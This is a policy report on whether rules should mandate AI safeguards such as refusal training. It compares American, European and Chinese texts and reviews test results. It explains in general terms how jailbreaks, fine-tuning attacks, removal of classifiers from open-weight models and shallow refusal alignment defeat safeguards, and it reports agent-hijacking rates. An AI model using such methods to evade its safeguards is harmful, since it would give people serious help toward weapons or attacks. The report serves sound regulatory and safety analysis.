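# Whether mandating specific AI safeguards, such as refusal training, locks in fragile defenses

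## The two arguments and the terms they use

An AI safeguard is a measure a developer takes to stop a model from helping people do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Governments and standards bodies now write rules about safeguards. They have to decide whether to require developers to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or to require that the model give no serious help with weapons and let developers work out how.

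Critics of the refusal wording argue that it locks in a method attackers already know how to defeat. Its defenders reply that nobody can check compliance with the other wording until something has gone wrong. Both arguments depend on a few technical terms and some older distinctions from the study of regulation.

### Safeguards and the attacks on them

To train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a developer first runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts text well. This gives the model broad abilities but, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, no built-in safety protocols. It may answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one.

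*Refusal training* is further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In the simplest version, the developer collects dangerous requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to respond that way. In another version, people compare answers, and the training rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. Sometimes a second AI system compares the answers instead, using written principles. Developers also attack their own models and train them to refuse where the attacks worked. These methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum describes current methods as changing surface behavior without altering the underlying capabilities.

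A *classifier* is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer. The company running the service can also use a classifier's results to flag an account for review. Running a classifier takes extra computing power, and a strict one will block some legitimate questions.

*Data filtering* means using keyword lists and automated sorting tools to find dangerous material in the training data and remove it, so that the model never learns it. Refusal training, by contrast, aims to make the model decline to help. Much of the material that filtering targets also has legitimate uses. Text about pathogens, for example, helps a model assist with vaccine research. Even after filtering, a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources, or a user may supply the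 missing information in the request.

Developers can also control who gets access to a model and evaluate it before release. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, covers both in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*. But the dispute about mandates is mostly about the three safeguards above and two ways of defeating them.

A *jailbreak* is an input written to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. The attacker needs only the access that any customer has. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain. It is much more serious because someone trying to build a weapon will have many questions, and a trick that works once would answer few of them. *Robustness* is how well a safeguard holds against people trying to defeat it, so a safeguard can work very well on ordinary users and still have little robustness.

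In a *fine-tuning attack*, a user trains the model further to remove its safeguards. This changes the model's weights, so the attacker no longer has to find an input that gets past the safeguards each time. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo refusal training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can at least inspect what its customers upload.

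That last protection disappears with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explain that whoever runs such a model can switch off a classifier. Refusal training travels with the weights, but a fine-tuning attack can remove it. Filtering lasts longer, since an attacker must teach the model what it never learned, and Tse and colleagues rate it among the most durable defenses. The developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or recall them. So a rule requiring classifiers might do a good deal for a model that stays on its developer's servers but almost nothing for an open-weight model.

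### Three kinds of duty

Regulators in other fields have faced the same choice of wording for decades. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one component of a problem or the whole problem. It is part of a study of hazardous industries by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

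A *technique mandate* requires a named method. For example, a building code may require fire doors of a stated thickness, which an inspector can enforce with a tape measure. Lawyers often call this command-and-control regulation, and The Regulatory Review's *Types of Regulation* (2016) describes it as the form most rules have traditionally taken. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, imagine an AI version that would require developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method described above that uses people's preferences between answers to steer training.

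An *outcome duty* requires a result and leaves the method to the developer. The fire code could require a door to resist fire for 30 minutes. The manufacturer may then use steel, timber or something not yet invented, provided the door passes.

Some outcome duties are much vaguer than a requirement that a fire door withstand thirty minutes in a test furnace. That test is a measurable stand-in for the code's ultimate aim, which is that people get out alive. A legislature can also write the ultimate aim directly into law. US workplace law, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure their workers. The National Academies class such general duties with liability, because their force comes largely from the penalties that follow an accident. "The model must not give serious help with weapons" is a general duty of this kind.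 A requirement that the model withstand a set number of hours of attack by expert testers would be closer to the fire door test.

A *process duty* requires the developer to assess, document and manage risk, but doesn't prescribe the method or the result. An everyday example is a rule requiring a written fire plan that sets out who does what when the alarm sounds. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that this approach can work where firms differ and regulators have trouble monitoring outputs. A demanding process duty may ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator then needs staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one, because without them a developer can write a plan and never use it.

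Real rules often mix these types. For example, a rule that workers must wear helmets that have passed an impact test specifies both the means of protection and the result it must achieve.

### The argument that mandates lock in fragile defenses

The case against technique mandates has three premises:

1. Rules name the techniques of their day.
2. Attackers routinely defeat those techniques.
3. A rule that names a technique keeps it in use and slows its replacement.

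Therefore, mandating specific techniques locks in fragile defenses. *Lock-in* here means that a method stays in use because a rule names it, even after better methods exist.

Whether rules name techniques is the easiest part to check, since it only requires reading the American, European and Chinese texts. The premise that they do is true if binding provisions require a particular method, and false if they require only results or procedures. The answer is less clear when a law names no method but the official guidance under it lists one that regulators accept as sufficient, because a cautious company will probably treat that guidance as the rule. A voluntary guideline with no such effect doesn't count.

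The claim that attackers routinely defeat the techniques has to be assessed separately for each safeguard, because refusal training could be fragile while data filtering holds up. The assessment depends on how often attacks succeed against current models, and on how much time, money and skill they require. "Routinely" could mean that an amateur succeeds in an afternoon, or that a paid team of specialists succeeds after some weeks. The premise is much stronger in the first case. It also matters whether the safeguard is used alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey published by the UK government, describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. A regulator could sensibly require a weak safeguard if it adds enough protection to the others.

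Most of the disagreement is likely to be about whether a rule keeps a technique in use. A rule could do this by ruling out alternatives. The National Academies note that prescriptive rules leave firms little room to switch when better methods become available, unless the rule is waived or repealed. A rule could also do this by reassuring firms that use the technique. The Mercatus Center, a US research center that favors performance standards, points out that a firm following a prescribed design can be confident that it complies. A firm that tries something new lacks that confidence and may decide to spend its money elsewhere.

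A mandate would not necessarily set off either mechanism. A rule that sets refusal training as a minimum leaves developers free to add other safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers already train almost all leading models to resist attacks, so the method might persist with or without a mandate. The premise would be true if rules in other regulated fields kept firms using a prescribed design after something better existed, and regulators did not amend those rules in time.

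How quickly a rule can be amended may matter more in AI than in other fields. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. If AI defenses need constant revision, any rule that takes years to change is a problem, even if the technique it originally required was good.

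### The reply that outcome duties cannot be enforced

Defenders of more specific rules answer with an argument of the same shape:

1. An outcome duty works only if someone can observe the outcome.
2. Catastrophic misuse is rare, and robustness is hard to measure.
3. So nobody can enforce the duty before harm occurs, and developers end up judging themselves.

The claim that enforcement requires an observable outcome is close to a truism. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* reports regulation scholar Cary Coglianese's warning that firms may meet a requirement on paper and evade its spirit if regulators cannot monitor compliance. Which outcome has to be observable remains an open question. A regulator can check a test result before release, but if the duty is to avoid a catastrophe, the regulator has to wait for one to observe a violation. The premise would fail altogether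 only if fear of later penalties made developers careful enough without monitoring.

Because catastrophes are rare, a clean record is nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a careless developer's model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a careful developer's model has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless developer still has about a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99^10), compared with 99% for the careful one. A regulator who sees ten years without a catastrophe has therefore learned almost nothing about which developer it is dealing with, even though one is ten times as dangerous. This part of the premise would be false if smaller incidents, such as near misses, were common enough to count and closely tracked the risk of catastrophe, as they might.

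The obvious solution is to measure robustness directly, but this is difficult, and better funding would only partly help. Testers can prove that a safeguard has a hole by breaking it, but if they fail, they have shown only that they didn't find one in the time they had. Easier measurements can mislead. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and concluded that refusal rates are a poor proxy for safety. A model can refuse many legitimate requests (*false refusals*) and still comply with harmful ones, so an inspector who counted refusals would rate it well. The premise about measurement would be false if independent teams testing the same model reached similar results, and if those results predicted how well the safeguard later held up against real attackers.

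The reply's conclusion from these difficulties is that enforcement has to wait for harm. The National Academies give two reasons not to wait. Firms may underestimate their liability, since they may not believe an accident will happen or bankruptcy may limit what they can lose, and where the harm could be catastrophic, penalties after the fact are unacceptable as the only means of control. The reply's further claim, that developers end up judging themselves, holds only if no outsider is in a position to judge them. That depends on who tests a model before release, how much access they get, whether they publish what they find, and whether anyone has the power to stop the release. A regulator with good access and that power could enforce an outcome duty, imperfectly, before anything went wrong.

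### How the arguments bear on each other

Both arguments could be sound. The reply doesn't show that a technique mandate would stop an attacker, since refusal training may be very easy to verify and still provide little safety. Likewise, even if the lock-in argument is entirely right, outcome duties are no easier to enforce. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, advises decision makers to consider how both performance-based rules and their alternatives will be enforced. If both arguments hold, the remaining options are some form of process duty, which depends on capable regulators, or a mixture of types.

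The two sides also seem to disagree about measurement. Critics of mandates say that attackers routinely defeat current safeguards, which assumes that someone has measured this, while defenders say that robustness is hard to measure. Both claims can be true, because it is much easier to show that a safeguard fails than to show that it holds. But a critic who relies on test results to call refusal training fragile has conceded that tests can inform a regulator, who could use the same tests to fail a model that breaks within a set number of hours. A pass would be weaker evidence than a fail, and the main crux between the two camps is probably how much weaker.

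## What the American, European and Chinese texts require

The lock-in argument starts from the premise that rules name the techniques in use when they are written. Draft guidelines from NIST, the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, and a Chinese national standard for chatbots and similar services all mention data filtering, classifiers and some form of safety training. This only weakly supports the argument, because a rule can mention a technique without requiring anyone to use it.

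A fire code could treat steel doors in four ways. It could name steel as an *example* of a suitable material, which a builder is free to ignore. It could make steel the *default*, which a builder must use unless another material does the job equally well. It could *require* steel *outright*. Or it could not mention steel and instead prescribe a furnace test that steel passes at the lowest cost. In that case the *test favors* steel, and most builders will probably buy it.

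Only the outright requirement is strictly a technique mandate. But a default comes close if builders have trouble proving that a substitute is as good, and a test can lead a whole industry to use the same material even if the code doesn't mention it.

### The American draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, wrote *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) as voluntary guidelines for developers of powerful general-purpose models. The guidelines set seven objectives, such as measuring the risk of misuse and reducing it before release, and suggest practices for reaching each one. Developers may choose other practices, but the institute advises them to document those just as thoroughly and explain why they work at least as well. In a binding rule, this would make the suggested practices a default, but in voluntary guidelines it is only advice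 about record-keeping.

Specific techniques appear in an appendix of example methods. Under training, the institute lists data filtering, refusal training, training that makes safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, and *unlearning*, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model. Under detecting and blocking misuse, it lists classifiers backed up by human reviewers. Other entries have little to do with the model itself, such as opening access to a small group first or helping scientists improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The last entry is to delay or stop development if no practical safeguard is enough. The institute says that the list is not exhaustive and that a developer should rely on any mitigation on it only where there is empirical evidence that it works.

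The institute included that condition because it considers current safeguards often brittle. It gives the example of refusal training, which an adversary can often get past by rewording a request. In its appendix on chemical and biological weapons, the institute is also cautious about how much filtering and refusal training can achieve.

For cyberattacks, the main problem is that harmful and legitimate requests can look identical. A request to find vulnerabilities in code might come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to exploit them. The institute therefore suggests combining refusals and request filters with other measures, such as monitoring an account's behavior over a longer period or giving verified defenders access before everyone else. It also expects attackers to adapt quickly and make once-effective controls outdated, which is close to the critics'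 argument against naming techniques.

The guidelines focus mainly on evidence. Before relying on a safeguard, a developer should have a *red team* (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) try to get past it. The red team should have resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, or extra help to make up the difference, and should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. The developer should also consider leaving a margin of safety, partly because people keep learning how to circumvent safeguards after release. If too much risk remains, the developer should consider changing or delaying the release. The guidelines are not binding, but if they were, they would impose a process duty. They don't specify how long a safeguard must withstand a red team to count as good enough.

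The draft also seems to have stalled, and no final version appears to have been published. The institute published a first version in July 2024, collected comments from more than 70 experts, and released the second draft in January 2025 with comments due by March 15, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. By November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

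Neither of two newer federal documents fills the gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes from two security agencies and a NIST center that is apparently CAISI under another new name. Its ten voluntary practices deal with AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. Its definition of such an incident excludes actions directed by an adversary, so the document doesn't cover misuse in the sense of AI 800-1. In August 2026, the White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It had not published the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, so outsiders couldn't check whether the framework names any techniques.

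### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce *systemic risks*, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms that arise from the most advanced capabilities. The Act leaves the methods largely open, and a code of practice fills in the detail. The part of the code on these duties, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, appeared in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations. Signatories must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

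Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. Until formal European standards become available, a company that signs and follows the Code can rely on it to show the Commission that it meets those duties. Signing doesn't bring the legal presumption of conformity that the Act reserves for European standards. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by some other adequate means, so one that would rather not devise its own proof has a good reason to treat the Code as if it were mandatory.

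Measure 5.1 covers safety mitigations, including safeguards against misuse. Signatories must implement appropriate mitigations, which includes making them "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. They must also take account of how they release the model. The measure lists eight examples of mitigations. The first three are data filtering, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Another is staged access, which can include withholding the model's parameters at first.

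Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be robust, and refusal training is one of several listed techniques a company might use to achieve that. Using a listed technique is not enough to comply. A company that only trains its model to refuse dangerous requests has not complied if limiting the risk depends on those refusals and jailbreaks get past them easily. For an open-weight model, the mitigations would also have to withstand fine-tuning attacks.

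The list also goes beyond the methods of 2025. It includes techniques that would give high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about a model's behavior, which were still largely a research goal when the Code appeared, and a catch-all for other emerging mitigations. Its example of data filtering is removing data that could give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, rather than data that contains dangerous knowledge.

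Refusals appear once more, in the report that a signatory must give the EU's AI Office for each model. The report must list, among other things, the topics on which the company intends the model to refuse. The drafters evidently expected models to refuse some requests, but this provision requires a company only to describe its refusal policy, which it could implement with any technique.

Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be "sufficiently" robust to make the systemic risks acceptable, but each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Those criteria must normally include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and the signatory must justify them and add a safety margin in case someone circumvents its mitigations. It must also test its mitigations against attack with up-to-date methods, and test more thoroughly the more its safety judgment depends on them. Qualified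 outside evaluators must normally take part, although a signatory can go ahead without them if it searches properly and finds none, or if the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. The signatory must also report the limitations of its mitigations. Measure 5.1 is therefore written as a duty to achieve an outcome, but signatories follow a process to determine what outcome is good enough.

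The Code is stricter about computer security. Measure 6.2 covers model theft and unauthorized access, and it refers to an appendix that lists specific measures for each objective. To prevent unauthorized access to stored parameters, for instance, a company should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. To keep intruders off its network, it should use multi-factor authentication and 802.1X, a standard for controlling which devices can connect. These measures are defaults, so a company may depart from one, perhaps because its systems work differently, but it must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the choice in its report.

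This part of the Code is also more specific about the attacker. Each signatory sets a goal that identifies the attackers its security should stop, which must include outside groups not working for a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Measure 5.1 has no comparable figures for people trying to jailbreak a model. This is probably because security engineers had decades of shared practice to draw on, while nobody had an equally settled list of reliable safeguards against misuse.

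Two recitals, introductory statements that guide how to read the commitments, bear directly on lock-in. In the first, signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. On that reading, a listed technique protects a company less as better ones appear, so the recital works against lock-in, provided that officials and companies can agree on what the forefront is.

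In the sixth recital, the signatories agree that if a company can demonstrate equal or better safety through other, more efficient means, its approach deserves recognition and consideration for wider use. This leaves room for new methods, but the company has to demonstrate the result, as it does for substitutes under Measure 6.2. It may be fairly easy to show that another form of encryption is as strong as the listed one, but it's much harder to show that a new safeguard resists jailbreaks as well as an old one when nobody can measure either of them very well. If regulators ever turned the examples in Measure 5.1 into defaults, permission to substitute could therefore help less than it appears to, because a company with a new safeguard would have to prove that it worked as well as the default.

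### The Chinese standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, together with universities and state bodies.

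GB/T marks a recommended national standard (mandatory ones are marked GB), so companies may formally decline to follow it. But the Standardization Administration of China states that the standard supports filing and registration, the procedures under which companies report to regulators services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Companies that have to file therefore have an obvious incentive to meet the standard. How strictly officials enforce it is less clear. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question how enforceable its stricter measures are when competition is so fierce and companies replace their models so quickly.

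The wording is firmest on data filtering. Before collecting material from a source, a company must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collection, then filter all training data, of every type, before training. The standard requires this filtering but lists keywords, classification models and manual spot checks only as examples of how to do it.

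Companies must also screen what users type. They must use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to detect illegal or unhealthy input, and must announce that they will suspend service or take similar measures against users who keep entering it. The assessment method at the back of the standard gives keywords and classifiers as examples of what an assessor might find, which suggests that companies don't have to use both. Either way, a company can't satisfy the clause by training its model to refuse and leaving the input unscreened. If the model runs on a user's own device, the company must also provide a module that reviews the output, with keyword libraries or something similar, and must update the libraries regularly when the device is online.

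The requirements for safety training are weaker. Companies must treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of its quality during training, and fine-tuning on safety data is given as one example of how to improve that safety. A later, firmer clause requires companies that find a safety problem while monitoring a running service to deal with it promptly and improve the model through targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "and other methods". This is about as close as any of the three texts comes to requiring refusal training, though "and other methods" still allows alternatives.

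The standard is much more direct about how a model must behave. At least 90% of a sample of the model's output must be free of all 31 listed risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy content, and it must answer all others, so a false refusal is also a failure. These requirements specify outcomes, and Appendix B contains methods for assessing them. The appendix is "for reference", so its figures illustrate how an assessor could check compliance but are not requirements.

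The figures are nonetheless specific. The assessor prepares a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and social risks, such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. The assessor also compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and updates both sets monthly. For the test, the assessor draws at least 300 questions from each set. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

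The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore can't pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. The model has to distinguish acceptable questions on a subject from forbidden ones.

Refusal training is the natural way to produce that behavior, although the test never requires it. A separate classifier might also be able to block the right questions, but Appendix B refers to the model's refusal rate, and it isn't clear that an outside block would count. An output classifier that catches bad answers clearly wouldn't help a company pass the 90% test, because the standard defines model-generated content as what comes directly out of the model, before any other processing. Filtering the training data might reduce the number of bad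 answers, but a model that lacks information may give a poor answer instead of refusing. The test therefore favors refusal training more strongly than a list of examples could.

Attackers get less attention. Companies must continuously monitor input to prevent malicious attacks, including *adversarial attacks*, in which someone crafts input to make a model misbehave. The assessor checks this by reviewing documents to see whether the company has a monitoring system, a way to detect attacks, and logs. Appendix B doesn't include an exercise in which anyone tries to jailbreak the model. One of the optional training measures is to build a bank of questions that make the model produce risky output and use it for improvement. This would help somewhat, but a company can choose other measures. So the 95% pass mark applies to a bank of test questions, and the method doesn't require testers to keep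 rewording a question until the model produces risky output.

The list of risks is the other major limitation. Besides the political and social risks and the kinds of discrimination, it includes five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights (such as defamation and breaches of privacy), and two concerns about accuracy and reliability in sensitive services. It has no category for chemical weapons, biological weapons or cyberattacks. A request for help with a weapon could probably fall under a broader category, such as endangering national security or content that other laws prohibit, but an assessor could fill every quota in the question banks without including any questions about pathogens or computer viruses.

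### How far each text is a technique mandate

The three texts treat the main safeguards as follows.

| | American draft | European Code | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Example | Example | Safety fine-tuning is an example; the refusal test favors it |
| Classifiers | Example | Example | Input screening required; classifiers are one means |
| Data filtering | Example | Example | Required for all training data |
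| Legal standing | Voluntary, never finalized as far as is known | Voluntary way to comply with binding law | Recommended, but supports filing with regulators |

None of the texts requires refusal training outright. For the American and European texts, the first premise of the lock-in argument is true only in the weak sense that they list current techniques as examples. The American draft isn't binding, and it warns developers not to trust the techniques without evidence. The European examples are backed by binding law, but a company can't comply just by picking one. The Code comes closest to mandating techniques in its security measures, but it allows substitutes there, and those techniques are much more mature.

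The Chinese standard partly mandates specific techniques. It isn't formally compulsory, but a company that follows it to file a service must use two of the three safeguards, and the test encourages the third. Most of the requirements specify a task rather than a tool, so a company could replace its data filter with a much better one and still comply. The exception is the keyword library, an old and simple tool for which the appendix specifies a size. A company with an excellent classifier might keep 10,000 keywords on file mainly because an assessor could look for them.

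A company in China can also be more certain that it has done enough than a European signatory with the same safeguards. Under the Chinese reference methods, an assessor marks an item compliant after obtaining all the expected results. Critics argue that this certainty discourages firms from trying anything new. The European signatory has to update its report if new evidence seriously undermines the case that its model's risks are acceptable, and a newly discovered jailbreak could well be such evidence.

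The critics worry mainly about weapons, where the first premise is weakest. The American and European texts cover weapons but let developers choose the technique. The Chinese provisions that come closest to a mandate were written mostly to address other harms. A regulator could easily combine the two approaches, though, by adopting the Chinese refusal test and filling its question bank with questions about pathogens. Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to use refusal training, even if it didn't mention the technique.

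## Refusal training: how it works and how well it holds

A rule that pushes developers toward refusal training is a problem only if refusals don't hold or if the rule crowds out something better. The lock-in argument assumes that refusals don't hold. This is clearly true for some models but much less clear for others, apparently because of differences in how developers did the training.

### How a developer trains a model to refuse

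A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Refusal training shifts these probabilities so that the model will probably refuse a dangerous request.

To train a model on example refusals, such as "I can't help with that", a developer adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the refusal more probable. The developer also mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse any request that contains the word "virus".

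In preference training, the developer often trains a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the main model to write answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so that the main model keeps its general abilities. The training maximizes the average of *r(x, y) − βD*, where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to request *x*, *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. But the penalty favors the smallest change that earns the reward, and a small change may be easy to undo.

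Newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so developers can train them to consider a written policy first. A model might work out which part of the policy covers a request and whether an exception applies before deciding what to say. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this reasoning helps models follow the company's guidelines and resist attempts to get around them. Unlike a model that has only learned from examples, a model that reasons about a policy can apply it to a disguised request that resembles nothing in the training set, as long as it recognizes what is being asked.

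OpenAI has also changed what it trains the model to do. The system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, says that developers have traditionally trained models either to help as much as possible with a request or to refuse it outright. This works well for openly malicious requests but can make a model brittle when users hide their purpose. It also works poorly for *dual-use* subjects, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI instead trains the model to give *safe completions*, rewarding it for helping as much as it safely can. For example, if a user asks how criminals break into hospital networks, the model could explain the common weaknesses and how to fix them without supplying a working attack.

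Safe completions probably improved the quality of answers more than robustness to jailbreaks. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes several groups of researchers who reportedly jailbroke the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 performed comparably to two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark.

The change is a problem for anyone drafting a rule about refusals. The American draft of January 2025 gave refusal training as an example, and seven months later a leading developer had moved away from the plain version. A model that gives a safe partial answer might also lose marks on a test that counts refusals, like the Chinese one, which has a 95% pass mark.

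### Why the result can be shallow

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, and it often changes little beyond the first few words of the answer. Qi and colleagues named the second problem *shallow safety alignment* in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024).

Researchers can see where training changed a model by comparing its probabilities before and after training at each token position. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum over possible tokens of *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is a token's probability after training and *Q* its probability before. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

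Suppose that a model can open its answer to a dangerous request only with a refusal or with help, and that training raises the chance of a refusal from 5% to 95%. The divergence between the trained and untrained models at that position is about 2.65 (using natural logarithms). Now suppose that twenty words into a harmful answer, the next harmful word has a 60% chance under the untrained model and a 58% chance under the trained one. The divergence there is less than 0.001. In this example, training changes how the model starts its answer much more than how it continues a harmful one.

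In ordinary use, once an answer has begun "I can't help with", the rest of a refusal tends to follow, even from a model that has had no safety training. Qi and colleagues tested this by making simple refusal openings more likely in an unaligned model, and its safety rose to about the level of an aligned one. But if anything causes the answer to open differently, the model may answer the harmful request, because safety training barely changed what the model writes after the opening. A model aligned this shallowly can therefore look safe in testing before release and fail soon afterwards.

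Later work suggests that the model often still recognizes the harm when this happens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then read the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as they got longer. The model's state at the ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal. So a developer could check for harm repeatedly while the model writes, instead of relying on the opening. But this requires control over how the model runs, and someone with a downloaded copy could leave the check out.

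*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) instead accepts that safety training will act mainly near the start of a response. It replaces the refusal opening with an explicit assessment of the request, followed by a decision that controls the rest of the response. The researchers measured the divergence token by token and found that it was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision, and then faded. The safety training therefore no longer rests on a few opening words, but this measurement doesn't show how often attackers would succeed.

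It's uncertain how well the 2024 diagnosis fits the strongest models of late 2026. *ShallowDefend* describes current alignment as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues rather than a new survey of leading models. Models that reason about a policy before answering may already spread the decision about whether to refuse over more tokens. But the weakness doesn't seem to have gone away. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was more robust to misuse overall than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but slightly worse at recovering from an opening it didn't generate.

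### What the DeepSeek tests found

In September 2025, CAISI, the center at NIST that replaced the U.S. AI Safety Institute, published tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

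CAISI found a similar gap for *agent hijacking*, in which an outsider plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on US frontier models. Hijacking differs from jailbreaking because the user is the victim rather than the attacker, but the two results together suggest that DeepSeek had put less work into making its models resist manipulation generally.

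The 94% and 8% figures come from one common attack technique, which the American developers had probably seen before. This kind of attack, which takes the least effort, nearly always worked against R1-0528 and mostly failed against the American models. A skilled attacker with more time could well do better than 8% against the American models, so the figure doesn't show that they were safe.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested weights on local machines and not the companies' hosted services. For DeepSeek, this is a fair test of the model's own refusals, but it leaves out any filters that DeepSeek runs on its service. The description can't be quite right for the four American models, because only gpt-oss has public weights. CAISI probably reached the other three through some kind of hosted access. If classifiers were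 running there, they may have blocked some of the requests, and part of the gap would then be due to the classifiers and not to refusal training.

TechRepublic also gives ranges: DeepSeek models complied in 95% to 100% of tests and American models in 5% to 12%. These don't exactly match the headline figures, presumably because the results are broken down differently. If gpt-oss was included in the jailbreak test, it complied at most 12% of the time, which is informative because it has no hosted classifier to protect it when someone runs it locally.

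The politics of the release are also a reason to look for confirmation from someone else. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary declaring that American AI dominates. Still, a gap of 86 percentage points is far too large to come from favorable presentation alone. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service in *Security Stress Test*, a report from the safety research group FAR.AI. The model blocked every direct harmful request but answered 98% to 100% of harmful requests under attacks that took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours.

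An amateur has that much time in an afternoon, so the strong form of the claim that attackers routinely defeat refusal training is true for V4-Pro. The model's perfect score on direct requests matters just as much to a regulator, because an inspector who tested only direct requests would have passed it.

That sounds a lot like the reference test in the Chinese standard, which DeepSeek helped draft. The evidence is only suggestive, but V4-Pro behaves as one would expect if the standard had led DeepSeek to build refusals that satisfy an examiner but don't stop anyone else.

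The dates don't settle the matter. CAISI published its results a month before the standard took effect, so the standard wasn't in force when the older models did so badly. But Georgetown's CSET, in notes to its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), traces the standard to a technical document of February 2024 and a draft of May 2024, so DeepSeek could have been preparing for similar requirements all along.

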